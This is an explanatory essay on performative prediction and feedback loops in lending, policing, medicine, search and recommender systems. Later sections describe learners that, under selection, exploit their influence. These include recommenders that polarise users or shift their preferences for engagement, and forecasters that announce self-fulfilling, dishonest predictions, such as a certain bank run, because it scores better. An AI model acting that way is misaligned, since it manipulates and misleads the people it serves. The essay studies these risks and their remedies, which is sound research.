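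Their simplest example has two groups, and a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely. Without any influence from forecasts, the outcome would happen to 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With a moderate influence (0.2 in their formula), the stable forecasts are 75% and 25%. The optimal forecasts are about 83% and 17%, although they produce true rates of only about 77% and 23%. Both sets of forecasts widen the gap between the groups, as the lender's rates do with Marta and her neighbour.

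One simulation of credit scoring started from real data on borrowers. The simulated borrowers changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers changed their details only a little, and failed to converge when they changed them a lot. In the simulation, these changes don't affect whether someone defaults, so it tests whether retraining converges, not whether it harms anyone.

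### Learning about people and changing them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can lower its performative risk in two ways. It can learn to describe people better as they are, or it can change them so that they become easier to describe. If the organisation currently uses model φ and considers switching to θ, the new model's performative risk is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

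The term before the brackets is the new model's loss on people as they are now. The term in brackets is the further change in loss caused by the new model's effect on people. If the lender switches its forecast from 0.75 to 1, the loss on its existing borrowers is 0.25, so the new forecast describes them less accurately than the old one. But the new forecast also changes the borrowers, which lowers the loss by 0.15, to 0.10.

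Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes "learning" and "steering". They focus mostly on changes that benefit the firm, but steering in the broader sense doesn't have to benefit anyone. *Emergent steering* is steering that arises from forecasting and retraining without any person or part of the system selecting for it. The rise in defaults from 30% to 75% fits this definition because retraining only matches forecasts to last year's outcomes.

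Whether steering improves the lender's accuracy depends on how borrowers respond, so the fall in error from 0.30 to 0.1875 does not show that the loop aimed for predictable borrowers. If the true risk were 0.2 + 0.6*q*, the same procedure, starting from zero, would settle at a forecast of 0.5. The expected error would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, which is higher than for any other forecast.

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often things happen, so that, for example, half of the people it gives a 50% chance of default do default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes, even within every subgroup one might define, and still have the highest possible performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never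 contradict the model.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticises this literature for treating performativity as a technical problem to solve by finding an equilibrium. It argues that all applied machine learning changes what it describes, and that the right response is continuous work with the institutions involved. The lending example supports part of this criticism. Perdomo and colleagues call the equilibrium desirable from the decision-maker's point of view, and the borrowers have no reason to agree. But people who care about the borrowers can still use the mathematics to distinguish a loop that settles at 0.75 from one that settles at 0.316.

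### How far a platform can move people

Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this influence in 2022, called *performative power*. An investigator picks a set of alternative actions that a firm could take, such as different ways of ranking posts. For each alternative *f*, she compares what would happen to each person *u* with what happens now, and averages the difference over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages:

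P = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))].

*z*(*u*) is the person's present outcome, *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is the outcome under the alternative, and "dist" measures how far apart they are. Suppose the lender currently announces 0.75 and could announce anything from 0 to 1. Announcing 1 would raise the default rate by 15 percentage points, and announcing 0 would lower it by 45. The lender's power over defaults is therefore 0.45. The measure counts the ability to help people as well as to harm them, whether or not the firm wants to do either.

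Competition can reduce this power. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfectly interchangeable services have none. If Marta could get the ordinary rate at another bank, the lender's forecast would hardly affect her. Competition would presumably protect her much less if both banks bought their scores from the same company.

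Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in a field experiment on web search. Their question came from an antitrust case that was partly about how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging the page. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

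Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension. Each time they searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly either left the results page unchanged or altered it, for instance by swapping the top two results or hiding the advertisements. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. The researchers collected 56,971 clicks from September 2023 to January 2024 and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data, nearly all of them on Google.

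Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down by one place. Moving it down by two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the lower place, the box and the advertisements together reduced the result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that every order they tested was close to a stable point, at least for an engine that gives all users the same order. An engine that ranked results by their past clicks would therefore keep whichever of these orders it started with. But they also found signs that Google's order reflects what users want. Its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

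The researchers personally approached volunteers they knew to be trustworthy, so the sample may not represent search users in general. The European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain, which makes the estimate more credible. The experiment measured immediate clicks and doesn't show whether search rankings change people's opinions or tastes.

### Patrols and crime records

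The best-known examples of runaway feedback come from predictive policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes PredPol, a program that US police forces used to decide where to patrol. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, so each recorded crime raises the expected rate in that area for a while. Because it learns only from recorded incidents, it predicts where crimes will be recorded, which may differ from where they happen.

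In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if the police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. They gave the program historical police records and used public-health data to build an artificial population of likely drug users. When they added the crimes that simulated patrols discovered to the program's data, it kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts diverged substantially from the true crime rates.

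Ensign and colleagues explain why with a mathematical model. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. Each morning he draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, and goes to A if it was red or B if it was black. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. The balls stand for recorded crimes, so the area with more records gets more visits.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should visit them equally often, but the long-run split of his visits depends on chance and on which balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one ball for each area, every split is equally likely. He can't learn that the areas are alike, because he collects no data on the area he isn't visiting.

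The result is more extreme when crime rates are unequal. If a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the share of visits to B eventually approaches 100%. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give B about 52%. The slightly higher rate in B adds slightly more black balls, which lead to more visits to B and so to more black balls.

Unlike the lending loop, this one changes where the police patrol and what they record, but not what residents do. It also depends on earlier visits, whereas Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data.

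The runaway result depends heavily on the assumption that only patrols discover crimes. Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the mixed case and conclude that reports can weaken the loop without removing it. Area A's fair share of patrols is 48%. If residents report crimes at the true rates, the formula gives A about 9% when reports make up 1% of the weight in the data, about 29% when they make up 5%, and about 46% when reports and discoveries have equal weight.

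They also show that changing only the data fed into the program can stop the runaway loop, so that the program learns the true crime rates. The aim is to stop an area from accumulating records merely because officers went there more often. This correction depends on the data being accurate in other respects. If residents of one area are reluctant to call the police, or officers record more offences there for the same behaviour, the forecasts will still be wrong.

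Both studies show how the loop works. Neither measures how strong it has been in a real police force.

### A prognosis that is accurate because it does harm

The policing loop needs many rounds, but a forecast can steer people the first time anyone uses it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model built from the hospital's old records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them.

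But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would benefit and kept it for those who wouldn't. The patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner, as the model predicted.

A hypothetical example shows how the model's measured accuracy changes. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without treatment. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance with treatment and a 20% chance without it. Doctors often judge such models by their *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the hospital uses the model, its discrimination is 0.60. Afterwards it is about 0.71, but only because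 more patients with fast-growing tumours die once treatment is withdrawn, which widens the gap in survival between the groups.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts in this way. For small-cell lung cancer, van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score, which doctors designed to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. They don't claim that the score harms patients.

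They prove when such harm can occur in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and before the model arrived, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. The model then leads the hospital to treat only one group. In this setting, a change in discrimination can mean opposite things:

| Patients the hospital now treats | Patients it treated before | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
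|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a poor prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the last row. The first row covers a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. If the drug works, fewer of them fall ill, and the model seems to get worse. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) makes the same point about schools that successfully help pupils at risk of dropping out. A monitoring team that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a useful tool.

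In computer experiments with a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling forecasts without assuming extreme values. In some cases, discrimination, the model's ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, rose by more than 0.1. They did not estimate how many hospitals have this problem.

Their more surprising result is that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for deciding on treatment. Suppose it forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive under both the old policy and the new one. Then the new policy hasn't changed their survival rate. A useful model should make some of its own forecasts wrong, and so will a harmful one. The lender's stable forecast of 0.75 is calibrated after use, but it would have been badly wrong about the same borrowers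 at the ordinary rate.

### Measuring the loop and correcting it

How far a forecast steers people, if at all, is therefore a causal question that accuracy alone can't settle. The most direct way to answer it is to vary the forecast at random, as the search experiment varied the order of results. A lender could do this by offering some applicants a rate slightly above or below the one their score implies.

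Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when an organisation can learn the effect of its forecasts from the data it already has. They train a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's details and the forecast that person received. If this works, the lender can estimate what would happen under a new scoring model before using it. It generally doesn't, because the old model gave everyone with the same details the same forecast. The data contain no one with Marta's file who received a low score, so the lender can't separate the effect of her score from the effect of her debts.

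They identify three situations in which the effect of a forecast can be told apart from the effect of the personal details it was based on. In the first, the old forecasts contained some randomness, perhaps added to protect privacy. In the second, the old model was more complicated than the true relation between people's details and their outcomes, so its forecasts varied in ways that this relation can't explain. In the third, forecasts came in a few discrete grades. If the lender sorts applicants into five risk bands, two people with almost identical files can fall on either side of a boundary and pay different rates. A jump in defaults at the boundary is then evidence that the rate caused it. All three work only if the organisation recorded the forecasts and the forecasts affected people's outcomes without changing who applied.

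Researchers used this approach in the Wisconsin study of early warnings about school dropout. If the warnings had led schools to help pupils effectively, being predicted high-risk would have made a pupil less likely to drop out, but the study found little or no such effect.

A lender that looks for a loop may still misread its data. Fybish and Susnjak explain that data can shift because of a model or for unrelated reasons, such as an ageing population. If defaults rise during a recession, the lender's retrained model will forecast higher risks, the lender will raise its rates, and the higher rates will cause more defaults. Retraining doesn't distinguish defaults caused by the recession from those caused by the higher rates. To separate them, the lender would need a group of similar borrowers whose rates don't depend on the forecast.

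An organisation that knows the effect must still decide how to use that knowledge. Kim and Perdomo show that a single model, trained on data in which decisions were random, can support good decisions under many different objectives. In the lending example, the lender could use such a model to find the rates that make its forecasts most accurate, which leads it to announce a risk of 1, or the rates at which the fewest people default, which leads it to announce a risk of 0.

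## When training rewards a predictor for influencing people

A lender that searched for the most accurate forecasts would announce that borrowers like Marta are certain to default. Training can produce the same kind of result without anyone searching for it, if it selects models by how well they do on data they have affected. Yearly retraining steers borrowers only because it follows the data, but this kind of selection may keep a model because it steered people.

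*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training rewards a predictor for influencing people. It considers a recommender that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, by driving away the unpredictable ones, or by altering what the others like. This is a problem because the developers specified the goal, accuracy, but not how the recommender may achieve it. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes.

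### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

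If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive away the harder-to-predict users. A training method that doesn't account for how recommendations affect who comes back will hide this incentive. A method that compares recommenders after a month of use may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which posts drive people away, or because changing users' interests is rewarded more.

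Developers routinely hide incentives from the models they train. For example, a model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so developers keep the test data out of its training. The incentive still exists, and a leak of the test data would reveal it to the model. Everitt and colleagues' causal graphs can show that an incentive exists, but not whether a given training method will reveal it to the model.

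Hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour. In the lending loop, the incentive to make borrowers more predictable is hidden from yearly retraining, and the loop changes borrowers anyway.

### A wrong forecast that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues designed very simple tests in which a learner would almost certainly pursue an incentive if training revealed it. In one, a learner forecasts two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, in every round. Both average 0, so the best forecast of each is 0. But if the forecast of *y*₂ is above 0.5, *y*₁ is exactly 0 in the next round.

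Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that forecasts 0 for both has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that always forecasts 0.51 for *y*₂ has an error of about 1.26 on that number, but no error on *y*₁ from the second round on. Its total error is lower, even though it forecasts *y*₂ less accurately than it could.

Ordinary training passed the test almost every time. After each round, it moves each forecast towards the number that came up, which pulls the forecast of *y*₂ towards 0. It doesn't use the fact that an earlier forecast made *y*₁ easy to predict.

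The researchers then kept the same loss function but added an *outer loop*, a second procedure that selects among learners while each one continues its ordinary training. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. A learner whose forecast of *y*₂ happens to rise above 0.5 has a lower total error, so the outer loop copies it. Learners in large populations often failed the test, and failure was more common when the outer loop selected more frequently.

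In another test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the present reward, which makes defecting the intended behaviour. Learners without an outer loop defected, but many cooperated when population-based training was added as the outer loop.

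Some learners cooperated even when the outer loop selected after every round, which is surprising because it then never adds up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the extra point for it. Selecting for the highest current reward therefore tends to select cooperators. They also tried an outer loop without this tendency, which adjusts the learners to increase their total reward over recent rounds. It produced cooperation only when it counted more than one round.

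A similar correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. The researchers ran Q-learning, the method behind Butlin's Atari example, with no weight on future rewards. From a specially chosen starting point, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs didn't correct this. Without that starting point, it always ended up defecting.

### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that gives a bad forecast to make *y*₁ easy has moved on by the time *y*₁ arrives, and another learner gets the benefit. The bad forecast therefore gives the first learner no advantage in the outer loop.

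In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers next built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic. It also makes users of that type more likely to return, especially if they already like the topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click. The researchers compared 20 learners trained with an outer loop that selected for accuracy with 20 trained without one, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

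The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner and more accurate overall. It also made the mix of users change faster and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

Users also changed without the outer loop, because the researchers had built the site that way. A more accurate recommender might also change users more because it shows them more of what they like, so the most informative comparison is between equally accurate recommenders. The recommenders trained with the outer loop changed users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

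The result held for a range of settings, as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than their interests. Context swapping did not work here. Each copy of the site develops a different audience, so a learner that moves between copies keeps serving users it hasn't adapted to. Swapping slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and did not significantly affect how much users changed when there was one.

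### Recommenders built to plan ahead

Developers train many recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period, which is enough to reveal the incentive to influence users without an outer loop. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans object that the small networks in Krueger and colleagues' experiments don't resemble these systems. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

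Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system can affect something it never observes. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends of his appeared in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend on interests that the record leaves out, and the articles people read can change those interests. If certain early recommendations tend to precede more clicks later, a reinforcement learner can benefit from that change without needing a description of anyone's opinions.

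In their simulation of political content, a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, and then succeeded more reliably with posts that matched the views it had produced. The simulation is much smaller than a real platform and assumes that posts can polarise people, but it shows that a standard algorithm will find and use this effect if it exists.

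How successful such a system appears depends on which of its users' preferences it is judged by. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and colleagues, compares a simulated recommender that maximises engagement with one that is also penalised for shifting preferences. The ordinary recommender scored 7.49 and the penalised one 5.28 when judged by the preferences users had after using it. The scores were −0.08 and 6.21 by the preferences users started with, and −1.09 and 4.57 by the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. A company that looked only at current engagement would prefer the ordinary recommender, even though its recommendations had almost no value by users' original preferences.

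A system can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an online shop whose system learns to shift customers' preferences because someone chose the reward badly or tested too little before launch. It adds that a company or an individual could also do this deliberately, for money or political advantage, and that most researchers ignore this possibility.

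### What studies of real platforms have found

The evidence from real platforms is much less specific than the simulations. Krueger and colleagues collect several studies, all from 2019 or earlier. Facebook's own researchers found that its news feed algorithm narrowed what people saw almost as much as their choice of friends did. Flaxman and Goel studied 50,000 internet users in the United States and found that social media and search engines were associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between people. Nguyen and colleagues found that a recommender offered its users a narrower range of options over time. In experiments on false news, seeing a story once made people more likely to believe it later.

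These findings make it plausible that recommendations change people, which is one assumption of the simulations. They don't show that any platform's training selected recommendations for that effect. A feed that only matched people's past clicks could also narrow what they see. Krueger and colleagues say they don't blame hidden incentives for all or even most of the problems of false news and polarisation.

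To find out, a researcher would need to compare what a platform's system recommends with what it would recommend if the posts it showed users had no later effect on them. Only the platform could easily run that experiment.

### Why no scoring rule guarantees honesty

To remove a predictor's incentive to influence people, a developer might try training it with a *strictly proper* scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models are both strictly proper.

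Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect outcomes. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public, which makes it a stable point. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, forecasts can influence outcomes in such a way that this forecast is the only honest one, yet another forecast has a better expected score. This can happen even when the influence is mild, meaning that a change in the forecast always changes the outcome probabilities by a smaller amount.

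The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose a forecaster moves an honest forecast by a small amount *d* towards certainty. The forecast is now slightly wrong, which worsens the expected score by an amount proportional to *d*². But it also makes the outcome slightly more certain, which improves the score by an amount proportional to *d*. When *d* is small, *d*² is much smaller, so the score improves overall. With two outcomes, a small move away from the honest forecast can always improve the score in this way unless the honest forecast is exactly 50% or the influence vanishes at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the influence is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it rules out some outcome entirely.

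They give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers see the forecast and react. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true if the newspaper announces them. Working out the expected squared error gives a different winner.

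| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An AI that chose its forecast to maximize its expected score would announce that a run on the bank was certain. This forecast would overstate the risk and harm the bank more than any other forecast.

For forecasts with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution. If the developer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can affect outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the developer likes. But every rule that does this penalises mistakes near some probabilities vastly more than the same mistakes near others, so a model trained with it might forecast poorly wherever the penalties are small. Some honest forecasts would also still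 score better than others, so the newspaper's AI would have a reason to prefer one stable point. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

In simulated forecasts with five outcomes and randomly chosen influences, errors above 5 to 10% were common. Real influences may be weaker or stronger than the random ones, so this figure is only a first indication.

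All these results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem disappears under repeated retraining like the lender's, which holds outcomes fixed while improving each forecast. If the retraining converges, it reaches an honest forecast, but which one depends on the first forecast. The newspaper's AI would settle at 0.1 if its first forecast was below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it was above.

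### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a machine that can forecast anything people ask about. Training repeatedly adjusts the machine so that its past forecasts would have been closer to what happened. The characters disagree about where this leads, and Demski doesn't settle who is right. An intern observes that several different forecasts might come true if the machine announced them, so it must choose among them. A mathematician replies that the training only moves forecasts towards past observations, without planning for a high score, and may cycle between forecasts without ever finding a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the strategies inside the machine to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing events that their rivals didn't expect.

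Krueger and colleagues' tests support both the mathematician and the economist. A single learner under ordinary training behaved as the mathematician expected. When an outer loop made many learners compete, those that influenced later outcomes often won.

*Predictors as Agents*, a forum post, argues that even a pure predictor would end up choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. Its example is a powerful model that forecasts what a camera in a research laboratory will record. The researchers consult the model, so its forecasts change what happens. Suppose one employee suspects a colleague of plotting against him. If the model forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she then denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, so, according to the post, the model will forecast whichever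 outcome is easier to predict in detail.

The author later added a note at the top saying this argument is wrong. Suppose the model forecasts the quarrel 70% of the time and the peace 30%. The quarrel will then happen 70% of the time, and training will match the model's forecasts to that proportion. If peace is easier to predict, the model will become better at describing it but won't forecast it more often. The author still expects simpler self-fulfilling forecasts to have more weight, because learning favours simple patterns, but doesn't regard this as optimisation.

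The correction still allows the proportions to change. In an example from the same debate, a forecast of A comes true 99% of the time and a forecast of B always comes true. If the machine forecasts A in a share *s* of cases, A happens in only 0.99*s* of them, so each round of retraining lowers the share by 1%. After enough rounds, the machine forecasts only B, the more reliable forecast, even though nothing in the training compared the two for reliability. This is emergent steering, like the rise in defaults.

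### Whether the predictor has a model of itself

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, gave a different reason to doubt that a predictor would look for self-fulfilling forecasts. To find one, a system has to work out what would happen if it announced each candidate forecast. A stock analyst about to publish a column that calls a share overvalued may realise that her readers will sell and make the column false, and write something else. But her check is an extra step. A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a forecast, and the data can't include the forecast it is about to make. Even if its model of the world contains a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, it may treat that machine like any other object rather than as itself.

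Evan Hubinger replied that machine learning favours simple models. A system that has to forecast its own behaviour could store the same information twice, once in its forecasting machinery and again in a description of that machinery. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and the system would then in effect have a model of itself. John_Maxwell answered that a system could share information in this way without recognising anything as itself. They didn't reach agreement.

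Lukas Finnveden's reply focuses on training instead. If developers release each forecast, wait for the outcome and select the systems that did well, a system that takes its own influence into account will beat one that doesn't. If they train the system on fixed past data and then freeze it, that advantage disappears. He and John_Maxwell found that they had been imagining different kinds of training. Krueger and colleagues' experiments make the dispute about self-models seem less important, since their learners were far too simple to have self-models. The learner in the forecasting test has only two adjustable numbers, and selection still led it to make the error that improved its score.

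In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell himself described ways a system could reach self-fulfilling forecasts without a self-model. In one example, the system believes that another machine is always right and that an important person will act on what that machine says. The system revises its account of the future until the other machine's forecast matches the events that follow from it. When asked for details, he wrote that he no longer thought this was certain to happen. In his other example, people keep asking the same question, and each answer takes account of their reaction to the last, until the answer stops changing.

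### Tracking the data or exploiting the influence

None of these works offers a general test for whether training has turned a side effect into something the system pursues. Their results suggest one, which is a proposal here and not an established method. It is to find a case in which the forecast that best fits the data differs from the forecast that gains most from its own influence, and see which one the system gives. A system that gives the first is *tracking*, and a system that gives the second is *exploiting*. In symbols, where *S*(*p*, *q*) is the expected score of forecast *p* when the true probabilities are *q*, a tracker moves from its present forecast *p*₀ to the *p* that maximises

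*S*(*p*, *f*(*p*₀)),

and an exploiter chooses the *p* that maximises

*S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)).

In the newspaper's case, a tracker settles at 0.1 or 0.9 and an exploiter announces 1. In Krueger and colleagues' forecasting test, a tracker forecasts 0 for *y*₂ and an exploiter forecasts slightly more than 0.5.

*Discovering Agents* proposes a test that changes a system's effects and checks whether its behaviour adapts. This test alone can't distinguish the tracker from the exploiter, because a retrained tracker adapts too. Suppose readers stop reacting to the newspaper, and 30% of such banks suffer a run whatever it announces. After retraining, both systems forecast 0.3, the tracker because the data have changed and the exploiter because reporting the true probability now scores best.

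A narrower version of the test can separate a tracker from an exploiter. The experimenter changes what would happen after a forecast the system isn't making, but not what happens after its current one. Suppose readers come to trust a forecast of 0 so completely that no run ever follows it, but react to every other forecast as before. A tracker that announces 0.9 gets the same data as last year and keeps announcing 0.9. An exploiter that announces 1 has an expected error of 0.054, which it could now reduce to 0 by announcing 0, and it will switch if it learns of the change.

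A system that never tries other forecasts and has no other source of information can't respond to the change. A negative result therefore shows only that the system isn't exploiting that particular influence under that training. The incentive may still exist, and a stronger learner or a different training method might reveal it.

By this test, the lender that refits its model every year is tracking. The lender that runs several versions for a year and keeps the one with the fewest errors may be exploiting, because its yearly choice works as an outer loop. If one version made its borrowers more predictable by charging them ruinous rates, the staff would keep that version for its accuracy. This can happen only if each version has its own borrowers. If all the versions share the same customers, every version benefits when one makes them more predictable, much as in context swapping.

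### Forecasts made as if nobody will read them

One remedy is to ask for a forecast of a world that the forecast can't affect. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work by Armstrong and O'Rorke, among others, on AI systems that forecast such worlds. John_Maxwell's follow-up suggests asking what will happen if everyone ignores both the answer and any other very accurate predictor. Someone who dislikes the forecast can then ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

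To train such a system, developers need outcomes that its forecasts didn't affect. The lender could hide the model's forecasts for a few randomly chosen applicants, charge them the ordinary rate, and train only on their loans. Training would then not reward the model for pushing borrowers into default. The lender would lose money on some risky loans and have less training data.

The model would then estimate how likely Marta is to default at the ordinary rate. If the lender still used that estimate to charge her more, the forecast would be too low. With this method, training no longer rewards the model for exploiting its influence, but the model still has that influence for as long as the lender acts on its scores.

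### Objectives that leave out influence

Researchers can't easily build a recommender that ignores its users, so they have tried changing its objective. Farquhar and colleagues' method leaves the recommender's influence out of its reward, which slowed the change in preferences but didn't stop it. The penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* goes further by discouraging shifts away from preferences that the designers consider safe.

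Krueger and colleagues warn that giving a system no reason to change people's preferences is different from giving it a reason to keep them the same. They often prefer giving it no reason to change them, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence, and a recommender shouldn't work against that. A penalty for changing preferences also needs a starting point that the designers are willing to defend. Users' original tastes may be the product of an earlier recommender, and no one knows exactly what their tastes would have become without one.

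### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most ambitious proposal is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument for Scientist AI's central part, a model that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. The model is meant to forecast what agents will do, and what will happen because of its own forecasts, without choosing those forecasts for their effects.

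They think current training can give a system goals in at least two ways. A model trained to continue human writing may imitate human drives. A model trained on people's approval is rewarded for its effect on them, which can lead it to flatter users, including vulnerable ones.

Bengio and colleagues' design labels its data to keep the model from imitating the people who wrote it. Most texts are recorded as claims made by a particular person, and only direct measurements, proofs and similar material count as facts. The model then has to treat a sentence such as "I must not be switched off" as evidence about its writer, and explain it rather than continue it. They state what this labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

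To avoid rewarding influence, they require *consequence-invariant* training, which depends only on a fixed set of data and the model's starting assumptions. Forecasts the model makes in use must not generate further training, and the results of those forecasts must not affect which future models the developers select. This rules out population-based training on live users. Strictly, it also rules out the lender's yearly retraining, because each year's data contain the effects of last year's scores. The requirement applies to the developers as well as the software, since a team that kept whichever finished model had done best in use would be doing the outer loop's selection by hand.

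Before releasing a forecast, a separate layer of software uses the model to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the forecast if the estimate is above a threshold. To cause serious harm despite this check, the model would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible models do this, and that consequence-invariant training does not favor them. They prove that the chance of ending up with one is small if these and other assumptions hold. The result therefore depends on the claim that dangerous models are rare, which they support with argument rather than experiments on a trained system.

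The guarantee does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and a system that uses the model may still be an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component among several, and calls for independent verification and controls on how people operate the whole system.

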